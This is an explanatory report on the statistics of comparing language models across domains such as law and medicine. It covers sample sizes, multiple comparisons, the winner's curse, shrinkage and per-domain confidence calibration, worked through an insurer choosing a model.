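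These formulas assume that each question is independent of the others. Legal questions often come in groups, such as five about the same contract, and a model that misreads the contract may get all five wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

The usual correction multiplies the number of questions needed by a *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\,r$, where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $r$ is the correlation, within a group, of the difference between the two models. If the insurer's 100 questions come from 20 contracts and $r$ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 100 questions give about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the paired margin of error grows from 7.0 to 9.4 points, which undoes most of the gain from pairing. Asking one question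 about each of 100 contracts would avoid this.

Published error margins may leave out several of these sources of noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### How many gaps on real leaderboards hold up?

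Kotawala checked whether each test on two public leaderboards of open models was large enough to detect the gaps in its scores with 80% power. To pass, a gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors wide, while ordinary significance requires only 1.96. Some of the "unresolved" gaps would therefore pass a conventional test.

Five small models were compared in pairs on four tasks from the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved.

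The second leaderboard used MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In its top ten, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models were unresolved. The average subject has only 859 questions. If the gaps within a subject were the same size as the overall gaps, Kotawala's figures imply that 7 of the 9 would be unresolved.

Treating each subject as a group of related questions raised the number of unresolved gaps in the overall ranking from 4 to 6. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would have been enough to establish that gap if they were treated as independent. Correcting for subjects raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains, because the gap came largely from a few subjects. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the higher-ranked model would lead on a new mix of subjects, though its lead in those few subjects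 could be quite secure. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in two left 5 gaps unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all 9 unresolved.

### Many comparisons and repeated looks

A 5% significance level means two equally good models will appear to differ in 5% of tests. If the insurer compares them in ten separate domains, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In the 64 comparisons of coding agents on GitHub, about three differences would have looked significant by chance if all the agents had been equally good.

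The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten domains, a gap must reach 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, and keeping 80% power takes about 70% more questions. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds more real differences. It tests the clearest result at 5% divided by ten, the next clearest at 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first failure. After such a correction, 14 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons were unresolved, up from 11.

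The correction works only if it counts every comparison made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore runs all pairwise comparisons, optionally by domain, and corrects for all of them together.

Checking the results while a test is still running creates the same problem. A team that looks every day and stops once one model seems to be ahead has many chances to mistake luck for a real lead. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times during each test. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30 to 51% of the runs.

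Their alternative uses an imaginary gambler who bets on every question that Model A will do better than Model B. The gambler always stakes half of the capital, which grows by half when only A is right, falls by half when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. Starting with eight questions in a row that only A gets right would be enough to reach that level (1.5⁸ = 25.6). Khosravi and Huo combine several such gamblers for every pair of models to derive a set of possible ranks for each model. These sets remain valid however often anyone checks the results.

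The models and the error level must be fixed in advance, and the questions must come in random order. A leaderboard that adds new models every week does not meet the first condition. This approach can also require more questions. With a similar method, Kotawala needed about twice as many on MMLU-Pro to resolve the same gap.

### Why the leader is usually overrated

The model with the highest score on a test is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 85% and answer different sets of 100 questions, the best score will average about 90.5%. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it will average about 89%. This overestimate is called the *winner's curse*, and it is worse in a single domain because chance affects scores more when there are fewer questions.

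Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the leader's score was inflated on 14 benchmarks. They used a *bootstrap*, which imitates new tests by redrawing from the existing tasks. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 samples and rescaled it to the benchmark's full size to get the amount to subtract from the leader's score. They also used the samples to measure how much each model's rank varied, and grouped models with overlapping plausible ranks into one tier.

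The LiveBench results show the effect of splitting a test by domain. The same 81 models were tested on all three parts, and the pooled test combines those parts.

| | Tasks | Leader's score | After correction | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 |
| Following instructions | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Pooled | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |

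The pooled test has a single leader, while 19 models share the top tier for following instructions. Instruction following needed the largest correction in the study, 3.9 points. The second largest, 3.1 points, was for an airline customer service test, which also has only 50 tasks. But the number of tasks isn't the only factor. A telecom test with 114 tasks had one clear leader at 98% and needed a correction of only 0.2 points.

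On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes and other software tasks, two systems tied for first place at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot. Xu and colleagues lower both scores by 0.9 points to correct for luck and put 13 of the 173 systems in the leading tier. Other ways of redrawing the tasks gave corrections of 1.1 to 1.2 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so a company that switched models after every new record would often have been reacting to chance.

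To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the leader's average error from 2.4 to 0.7 points. But it is an average for first place, so it doesn't measure how lucky a particular leader was. The tiers also depend on the chosen confidence level: the tier of 13 systems at 80% grows to 29 at 99%. A buyer can get a more direct estimate by testing the chosen model on questions that played no part in the choice.

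### A set of possible winners

An overrated leader can still be the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured how often this happens by simulating tests modelled on the second edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time.

The paper proposes reporting a *confidence set of winners* instead of a single name. A model leaves the set only if another beats it by more than chance can explain, after correcting for the number of models. At 95% confidence, the sets contained 8 to 35 models. Large sets may not be a serious problem for a buyer, because if the top 20 models are almost equally good, picking the second best instead of the best makes little difference. A large set mainly means that the test gives no strong reason to pay more for the leader.

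Sometimes the evidence does point to one model. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) calculated a similar set from Arena's votes, and that set contained only one model.

An Arena lead can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the few whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, now long outdated. In the removed votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

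Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their finding therefore means that the two versions were practically tied, which a margin of error would also have shown. The specialised arenas in the study were less fragile, although they had fewer votes. Changing the leader meant removing 18 of 10,501 votes for web development and 61 of 24,469 for search. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much sturdier, and changing its leader meant removing 92 of 3,355 votes. So a small domain ranking can be more secure than a large general one if the best model leads by enough.

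### Shrinking a surprising result

A deployer often has to choose a model before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose an insurer finds that Model A leads Model B by 4 points on a large general test, but B leads by 6 points on 100 legal questions. The legal result is 10 points away from the 4-point lead for A that the overall scores predict. The insurer could trust the legal test and pick B, or dismiss it as noise and pick A. *Shrinkage* is a compromise that moves the noisy domain result toward what the models' other results predict.

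The amount depends on two quantities. The first is how much true domain gaps usually depart from the overall gap. Suppose that these departures have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points. The second is the sampling error $\sigma$, which is 5 points for 100 questions without pairing. Observed departures then have a variance of 3² + 5² = 34, of which only 9 comes from real differences between domains. On average, 9/34 of an observed departure is therefore real:

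$$\text{estimated departure} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{observed departure} = \frac{9}{34} \times 10 \approx 2.6$$

B won the legal test, but subtracting 2.6 from A's overall lead of 4 points still leaves A ahead by 1.4 points in law. The same win on a larger test would deserve more trust.

| Legal questions | Sampling error | Share of the departure that counts | Estimated gap in law | Chance that B is really better in law |
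|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 26% | A leads by 1.4 | 30% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 59% | B leads by 1.9 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 85% | B leads by 4.5 | over 99% |

The insurer can estimate $\tau$ from the test itself. If the observed departures across many domains have a variance of 34 and sampling error accounts for 25, the remaining 9 is $\tau^2$. With only three or four domains, this estimate is very rough.

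The formula is standard, and *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that shrinkage helps most when the share that counts is small. Medical researchers use the formula for results in subgroups of patients, which are also noisy and easy to overinterpret. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrunken estimates can predict better than the raw subgroup results. However, shrinkage assumes that the domain is not special for either model. If B's developer had trained it on case law, a 6-point lead in law would be expected, and pulling it toward the overall result would be a mistake.

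### Borrowing strength across subjects

The same idea works for many models and subjects at once. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, applied it to the answers of 4,272 open models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Its 56 subjects have between 91 and 1,534 questions each, with a median of 173. Their program estimates each model's ability in each subject, together with a general ability, by minimising

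$$\sum_t \frac{\text{misfit}_t}{J_t} + \lambda \sum_t \sqrt{1 - r_t^2}$$

The first part measures how badly the estimated abilities in subject $t$ fit the answers to its $J_t$ questions. The second penalizes subjects that differ from the general ranking. Here $r_t$ is the correlation between the models' abilities in the subject and their general abilities. If $\lambda$ is zero, the program estimates each subject separately, and if it is very large, all subjects get the same ranking. Xie and colleagues chose a value in between by testing how well the estimates predicted answers left out of the fitting.

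In simulations with 100 models and 18 domains of 50 to 100 questions, this joint method was more accurate than estimating each domain separately, whether the domains were similar or fairly different. Using one ranking for all domains worked equally well when they were similar, but much worse when they were not.

On MMLU, the rankings for most subjects closely matched the general ranking. The rank correlation was 0.99 for both professional law and professional medicine, but only 0.70 for "global facts" and 0.44 for college mathematics. Using a single shared ranking would have moved 271 models down by more than 1,000 places, so the differences between subjects were worth keeping.

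The insurer should still run a legal test despite the high correlations. The penalty pulls subjects toward the general ranking, and the correlations would be lower among close rivals because their abilities span a narrower range. In addition, about 98% of the models are community variants of a few base models. Uninformative questions are another problem for small domains. About a fifth of the questions gave no information about ability, and better models did slightly worse on them on average. Many of these questions were in professional law. Faulty or ambiguous questions could explain this, so a legal test may provide less evidence than its length suggests.

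### Domains without an answer key

Marking answers is expensive, especially when it takes a lawyer or a doctor. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the domains in which a model does best and worst without marking its answers in them. They used examples from one domain to train or prompt a second model to predict the first model's mistakes, then counted the mistakes it predicted in each of the other domains. The method does not compare models with each other.

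For models that detect offensive tweets from 15 American cities, the best error predictor, Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order. For models that judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories, Gemma-3-12B's correlation was about zero, and the best predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 0.39. One reason is that true accuracy varied more between cities (a standard deviation of 2.8 points) than between product categories (1.5 points). When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

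So the method works best when the differences are large, but it does not show in advance whether they are. The insurer could use it to decide which kinds of request its experts should mark first, but not to replace the marking.

### Planning the test

Suppose the insurer wants to compare three models in law, medicine and bug fixing. It could address these problems with the following test.

1. Decide which gap would matter. Three models form three pairs, so there are nine comparisons across the three domains. To find a 5-point gap with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction, the insurer needs about 670 shared questions per domain. If it can afford only 200, it should expect to find gaps of 9 points or more.
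2. Draw the questions at random from past requests, using as many different contracts, patients and software projects as possible.
3. Give every model the same questions, each of them several times if the budget allows.
4. Calculate the gaps question by question, allow for related questions, and apply Holm's method to all nine comparisons.
5. For each domain, list the models that could still be the best. Use shrunken estimates to choose among them.
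6. Test the chosen model on new questions to find out how accurate it really is.

The insurer should first write down its domains and how it will sort questions into them. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many comparisons there were, and nobody can count the domains that someone would have tried if the first ones had shown nothing interesting. With 50 possible topics, two equally good models have a 92% chance of differing "significantly" in at least one. Someone who defines the domains after seeing the answers can produce a spurious difference even more easily, as with the deliberately chosen groups that reverse any overall result.

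The insurer may still notice an unexpected pattern, such as Model B doing very well on questions about flood damage. That is a good reason to compare the models again on new questions about flood damage. The old questions cannot confirm the pattern, because the insurer found it in them.

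## Does a model's stated confidence mean the same in every domain?

An accuracy test shows how often a model is right in a domain, but not which of its answers are wrong. Many models can give a confidence level for each answer, either by stating a percentage or through the probabilities they assign to the words they produce. But "80% sure" often means quite different things in different domains, so the insurer can't assume that a legal answer and a calculation with that label are equally likely to be right.

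### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

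$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. An ECE of 0.15 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, though it could be too high or too low.

The *Brier score* works on single answers. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

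$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two invented models to show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Model H is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Model J is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

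| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 50% |
| Model J | 80% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.074 | 100% |

Model H is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer can't use its confidence to find the wrong answers. Model J's percentages are too high on average, yet discarding its 60% answers removes every mistake. Model J has the better Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers use the word "calibration" for both properties. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses it for discrimination, so a claim that a model is "well calibrated in law" means little unless the reader knows which property it refers to.

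### How pooling hides opposite errors

Suppose a model answers 100 legal and 100 mathematical questions and states 80% confidence every time. It gets 65 legal and 95 mathematical answers right. That is 160 of 200, or 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for the pooled answers is zero, but the ECE within each domain is 0.15. The insurer's lawyers would expect 20 wrong answers in 100 and get 35.

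Pooling can only hide such errors, never add to them. In any bin, let $e_d$ be the confidence minus the accuracy in domain $d$, and $w_d$ the domain's share of the answers. Then

$$\Bigl|\sum_d w_d\, e_d\Bigr| \le \sum_d w_d\, |e_d|$$

The left side is the pooled error, where +0.15 and −0.15 cancel. The right side is the average error within the domains.

In real data, a pooled calibration figure can hide larger errors within groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured one model's calibration on 1,065 items, grouped by the kind of decision. The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073, but the average over the groups was 0.143. Confidence was 5 points too low for choices among three to five options and 22 points too high for choices among eleven or more. The three-to-five-option group dominated the pooled figure because it had 681 of the items.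 *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a pooled calibration gap of under 2 points for a program that predicts whether an AI agent will succeed, but gaps of 10 to 15 points for some individual targets.

One remedy is to calculate the error in each domain and average the results, so that every domain has equal weight. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) do this across six domains in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, taking the same number of questions from each so that none would dominate. But an average can still look acceptable when the error in one domain is very large. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) therefore sets a limit that every domain must meet separately. The insurer has only three domains, so its simplest solution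 is to look at all three errors, including their signs.

ECE is less reliable in small domains because it counts random error as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, and one with 1,000 answers about 0.03. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that this bias is worse for well-calibrated models. Some of the rise from 0.073 to 0.143 may therefore come from splitting the items into smaller groups. Average confidence minus accuracy, computed without bins, is a safer measure for a small domain.

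### Hard and easy questions

The best-documented cause of these differences is how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, having registered most of their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting every question equally gives about 81% and 72%, based on the paper's tables, which is also a nine-point gap. The average gap combines large overconfidence in some cases with large underconfidence in others. The table gives stated confidence first and accuracy second.

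| | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | True-or-false trivia | Reading questions from the SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 93% / 85% | 79% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 92% / 84% | 83% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 99% / 85% | 93% / 99% |
| o3 | 82% / 97% | 83% / 86% | 76% / 98% |

GPT-4o stated lower confidence in its reading answers than in its logic puzzle answers, although it got nearly all the reading questions right and most of the puzzles wrong. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how hard a domain's questions are for a particular model, and switching to a better model can turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

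Michael and colleagues compared the six sets by difficulty only after seeing the results, and the sets differ in much besides difficulty. They therefore also wrote a test that keeps the subject constant. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true chance. The models' average stated confidence rose from 34% for the 1-year range to 81% for the 20-year range, while the true chance rose from 10% to 92%. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Some models had evidently memorised the life tables, but the pattern also appeared in answers that showed no sign of this.

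Most of these models are now out of date. Newer ones do better on some tests, but the problem persists. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the best calibration on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test with 14 subjects. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was 10 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was almost 60 points.

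### Discrimination in different domains

Discrimination also varies by domain. Cacioli gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 trivia questions and used the probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence. Cacioli then measured the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that this confidence removed. Science and technology was the weakest of six domains for all four models, with shares from 8% to 26%, compared with 28% to 35% for pop culture. For two of the models, another domain was almost as weak. Gemma 2 got 7.9% in science and 8.4% in geography, and the base version of Llama 3 got 25.6% in science and 26.9% in sports.

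These figures come from a corrected version dated July 2026. The original scoring program often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and it rejected 53% of one model's correct answers. After the correction, Cacioli withdrew the claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence, and the result for science became more uniform. About 18% of the answers the new program rejects are actually correct.

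*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a larger study by the same researcher, also finds science weak. Cacioli asked 33 recent models to state their confidence in their answers to 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older test. The average AUROC was 75% for applied and professional subjects and about 66% for both natural science and formal reasoning. This ranking held when Cacioli redrew the questions or left out imprecise results, so the lead of applied subjects over science is well established for this test.

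The same is not true of single models. When Cacioli split the questions in half, a model's pattern across the six domains in one half barely resembled its pattern in the other, with a median correlation of 0.16. Discrimination is hard to measure in accurate models because they make few mistakes, and the median domain had only 20 wrong answers per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exceptionally large gap between domains that was not visible in its overall figure of 71%. It scored 89% in applied subjects and 49% in natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

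The method used to calculate confidence can also create differences between domains. One popular method is to ask a model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model is asked two questions 20 times each and answers 18 correctly in both cases. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, which has one right answer, it gets a confidence of 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, its correct replies are split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the confidence drops to 0.3. On their benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time when a question had one correct answer and 62% when it had six, but its confidence by this method fell from 51% to 36%. An insurer using this method would get misleadingly low confidence wherever several treatments or legal arguments are acceptable.

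### Evidence against large domain differences

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (September 2026), Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler reported that discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, stays broadly stable as questions become more specialised. They tested five models on general questions about common misconceptions, academic questions from MMLU, and questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The figures for the largest and smallest models use whichever of nine methods worked best in each case.

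| | General | Academic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accuracy | 74% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1: AUROC | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Ministral-3-3B: accuracy | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Ministral-3-3B: AUROC | 62% | 72% | 74% |

Accuracy falls steadily and the AUROC doesn't, which is good evidence that models' confidence doesn't get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in specialised fields. But "stable" here still includes changes of 9 to 12 points. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the confidences. If a model added 20 points to its confidence on every medical answer, its AUROC for medicine would stay the same, so the study can't show whether 80% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in medicine as elsewhere.

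This result is more consistent with the other evidence than it first appears. In Cacioli's atlas, applied subjects had the lowest accuracy, but they were also where confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. Hard questions seem to inflate a model's stated confidence without necessarily spoiling how it ranks its answers, and inflated confidence is much easier to correct than a random ranking.

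A more awkward objection is that the measured error depends on how confidence is recorded. On multiple-choice questions, a program reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 30% and the other letters 10% together, and spreads the remaining 60% over words such as "The". The confidence in "A" can be recorded as 30%, or as 30 / 40 = 75% if only the letters count. Both are defensible, and researchers often don't report which they used. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models and found that this choice shifted the ECE by 0.149 on average, as much as the entire legal error in the invented example.

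In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, the stated confidence of all five main models on MMLU-Pro was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and it stayed far too high when the researchers asked for it in a different way. On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the letter probabilities and sometimes worse. A 60-point gap between two domains is therefore probably real, but a 10-point gap may come from the method, especially if one domain has multiple-choice questions and the other has free text. The insurer should use the same format and method in every domain.

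### A separate correction for each domain

If the percentages are wrong but their order is useful, a deployer can convert them without changing the model. It needs a sample of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to this sample and turns a stated confidence $s$ into a corrected one, $q$:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a \,\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b$$

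*Temperature scaling* is a simpler version with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes it toward 0% or 100%.

In the invented example, a single correction for all answers would change nothing, because average confidence already matches accuracy when the two domains are pooled. Separate corrections use a temperature of 2.24 for law, which lowers 80% to 65%, and 0.47 for mathematics, which raises 80% to 95%. The legal correction would also lower 95% to 79%, but no answer in the sample had that confidence, so the 79% figure depends on the formula being right.

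Such a correction never changes how answers rank within a domain, so it can't improve discrimination there, but it can across domains. Before the correction, all 200 answers had the same confidence and the pooled AUROC was 50%. Afterwards, the mathematical answers rank above the legal ones, which raises the AUROC to 73%. The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.1375.

The method also works for confidence that a model expresses in words. In Yeh, Dong and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), other models read an answer and estimate how sure it sounds. Platt scaling corrects the estimate, and another model rewrites the answer to match it, using a phrase such as "probably". This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions from the same source as those used to fit the correction.

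### Many overlapping groups at once

Separate corrections become awkward when domains overlap. A question about the rules for prescribing opioids is both legal and medical, and the two corrections may disagree. *Multicalibration* requires the confidence to be right in every group at once, even if an answer belongs to several. For each group $g$, it sets a limit on the squared calibration error:

$$\sum_v P(\text{confidence} = v \mid g)\,\bigl(v - u_{g,v}\bigr)^2 \le \frac{\alpha}{P(g)}$$

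Here $u_{g,v}$ is the share of correct answers among those in group $g$ with confidence $v$, $P(g)$ is the group's share of all answers, and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the deployer chooses. The formula allows larger errors in smaller groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group with half of all answers can have a typical error of up to 4.5 points, and a group with a tenth of them can have one of up to 10 points. If dosage questions are rare but dangerous, the insurer needs a stricter tolerance than it would for the average request.

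Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard algorithm for reaching this goal:

1. Start with the model's confidence for each marked answer, rounded to a limited number of levels.
2. For every combination of group and level, compare the confidence $v$ with the actual share of right answers $u$. Multiply $(v-u)^2$ by the combination's share of all answers.
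3. Take the combination with the largest result and replace its confidence with $u$.
4. Repeat until every group is within the limit.
5. Apply the same sequence of corrections to new answers.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the marked answers by exactly the amount calculated in step 2. Suppose the insurer has marked 100 answers that the model gave with 80% confidence. Of these, 40 are only legal (24 right), 40 are only medical (38 right) and 20 are both (10 right).

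| Correction | Only legal | Only medical | Both | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.208 |
| Legal answers at 80% | 57% | 80% | 57% | 0.175 |
| Medical answers at 80% | 57% | 95% | 57% | 0.166 |
| Medical answers at 57% | 57% | 95% | 50% | 0.165 |
| Legal answers at 57% | 60% | 95% | 50% | 0.165 |

At first the medical group looks perfectly calibrated, because 48 of its 60 answers are right. The correction for law shows that opposite errors had cancelled out in the medical group too. After four corrections, each column matches its actual share of right answers. With so few answers, the last two corrections could easily be fitting noise, and a sensible tolerance would stop the algorithm before it made them.

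The main difficulty is getting enough marked data, which must resemble the questions the model will be asked in use. Forty groups and ten confidence levels make 400 combinations, so even 4,000 marked answers leave only about ten for each if the groups don't overlap. An insurer with a few hundred marked answers would do better with three domains and one simple correction for each.

### Reading the model's reasoning

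Even within one topic and one confidence level, overconfidence in some answers can offset underconfidence in others. Fedorova and colleagues found this when they tested the small model Qwen3-8B on computer security questions from MMLU. After a correction by topic, answers with 70 to 80% confidence seemed well calibrated, with 76% confidence and 75% accuracy. But when the written reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the others.

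Fedorova and colleagues' October 2026 version therefore adds groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. The algorithm then treats answers whose reasoning includes a correction as a group, just as it does answers to law questions. The reasoning doesn't have to show accurately how the model reached its answer, as long as these features correlate with errors. The researchers compared the Brier scores on four tests, using answers held out from the fitting.

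| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The single correction brings most of the improvement but leaves large errors in some topics. In the worst MMLU topic, the typical error was still about 25 points, and topic groups reduced it to about 18. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by another 5 to 15% but did not consistently improve calibration by topic. Topic groups are therefore enough for a deployer who wants 80% confidence on law questions to mean that 80% of the answers are correct. The reasoning groups help more with telling right from wrong answers within law, but only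 if the deployer can see the model's reasoning.

### Using a correction in another domain

Reusing a correction from one domain in another avoids the expense of marking more answers, but risks making the model's confidence less reliable. Fedorova and colleagues tried all twelve such transfers among their four tests. One example of the risk is PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. The Brier score on that test was 0.382 without any correction.

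| Correction fitted on | One for all answers | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| PopQA itself | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Applying the topic correction from MMLU to PopQA was worse than applying none. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction that fits MMLU gives far too much confidence on PopQA. Topic corrections made results worse in three of the twelve transfers, all between PopQA and one of the two multiple-choice tests. Transfer between those two tests worked well. A topic correction from MMLU lowered the score on MMLU-Pro from 0.359 to 0.171, close to the 0.163 from a correction fitted on MMLU-Pro itself. Corrections based on reasoning groups usually transferred better than those based on topics, perhaps because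 an expression of doubt means much the same in any subject.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found that the difference in accuracy between two domains is a poor guide to whether a correction can be safely transferred from one to the other. They studied models that grade other models' answers, in 1,176 transfers among eight types of task. In the main analysis, the correlation between the accuracy gap and whether a transferred correction failed was 0.25, and the data were also consistent with no correlation.

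They also prove that knowing the accuracy gap between two domains isn't enough to correct a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives half its legal answers 25% confidence and half 75%, and these figures match how often the answers are right. In medicine, it gives the same mix of confidences, but the answers with 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those with 75% confidence are right only 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, so the gap is zero, yet a correction based on the legal answers would be off by 50 points on every medical answer. A related proof shows that without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain using only answers that haven't been marked right or wrong.

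A few marked answers from the new domain help a lot. Platt scaling fitted in another domain did harm in 34% of the transfers, while temperature scaling with 16 marked answers from the right domain did harm in 9%. Some of that difference may be because temperature scaling is the simpler method, and each test used only 24 answers. Sixteen answers are too few for a precise correction, since an accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of 23 points. With 100 marked answers per domain, the insurer could reduce that to about 9 points.

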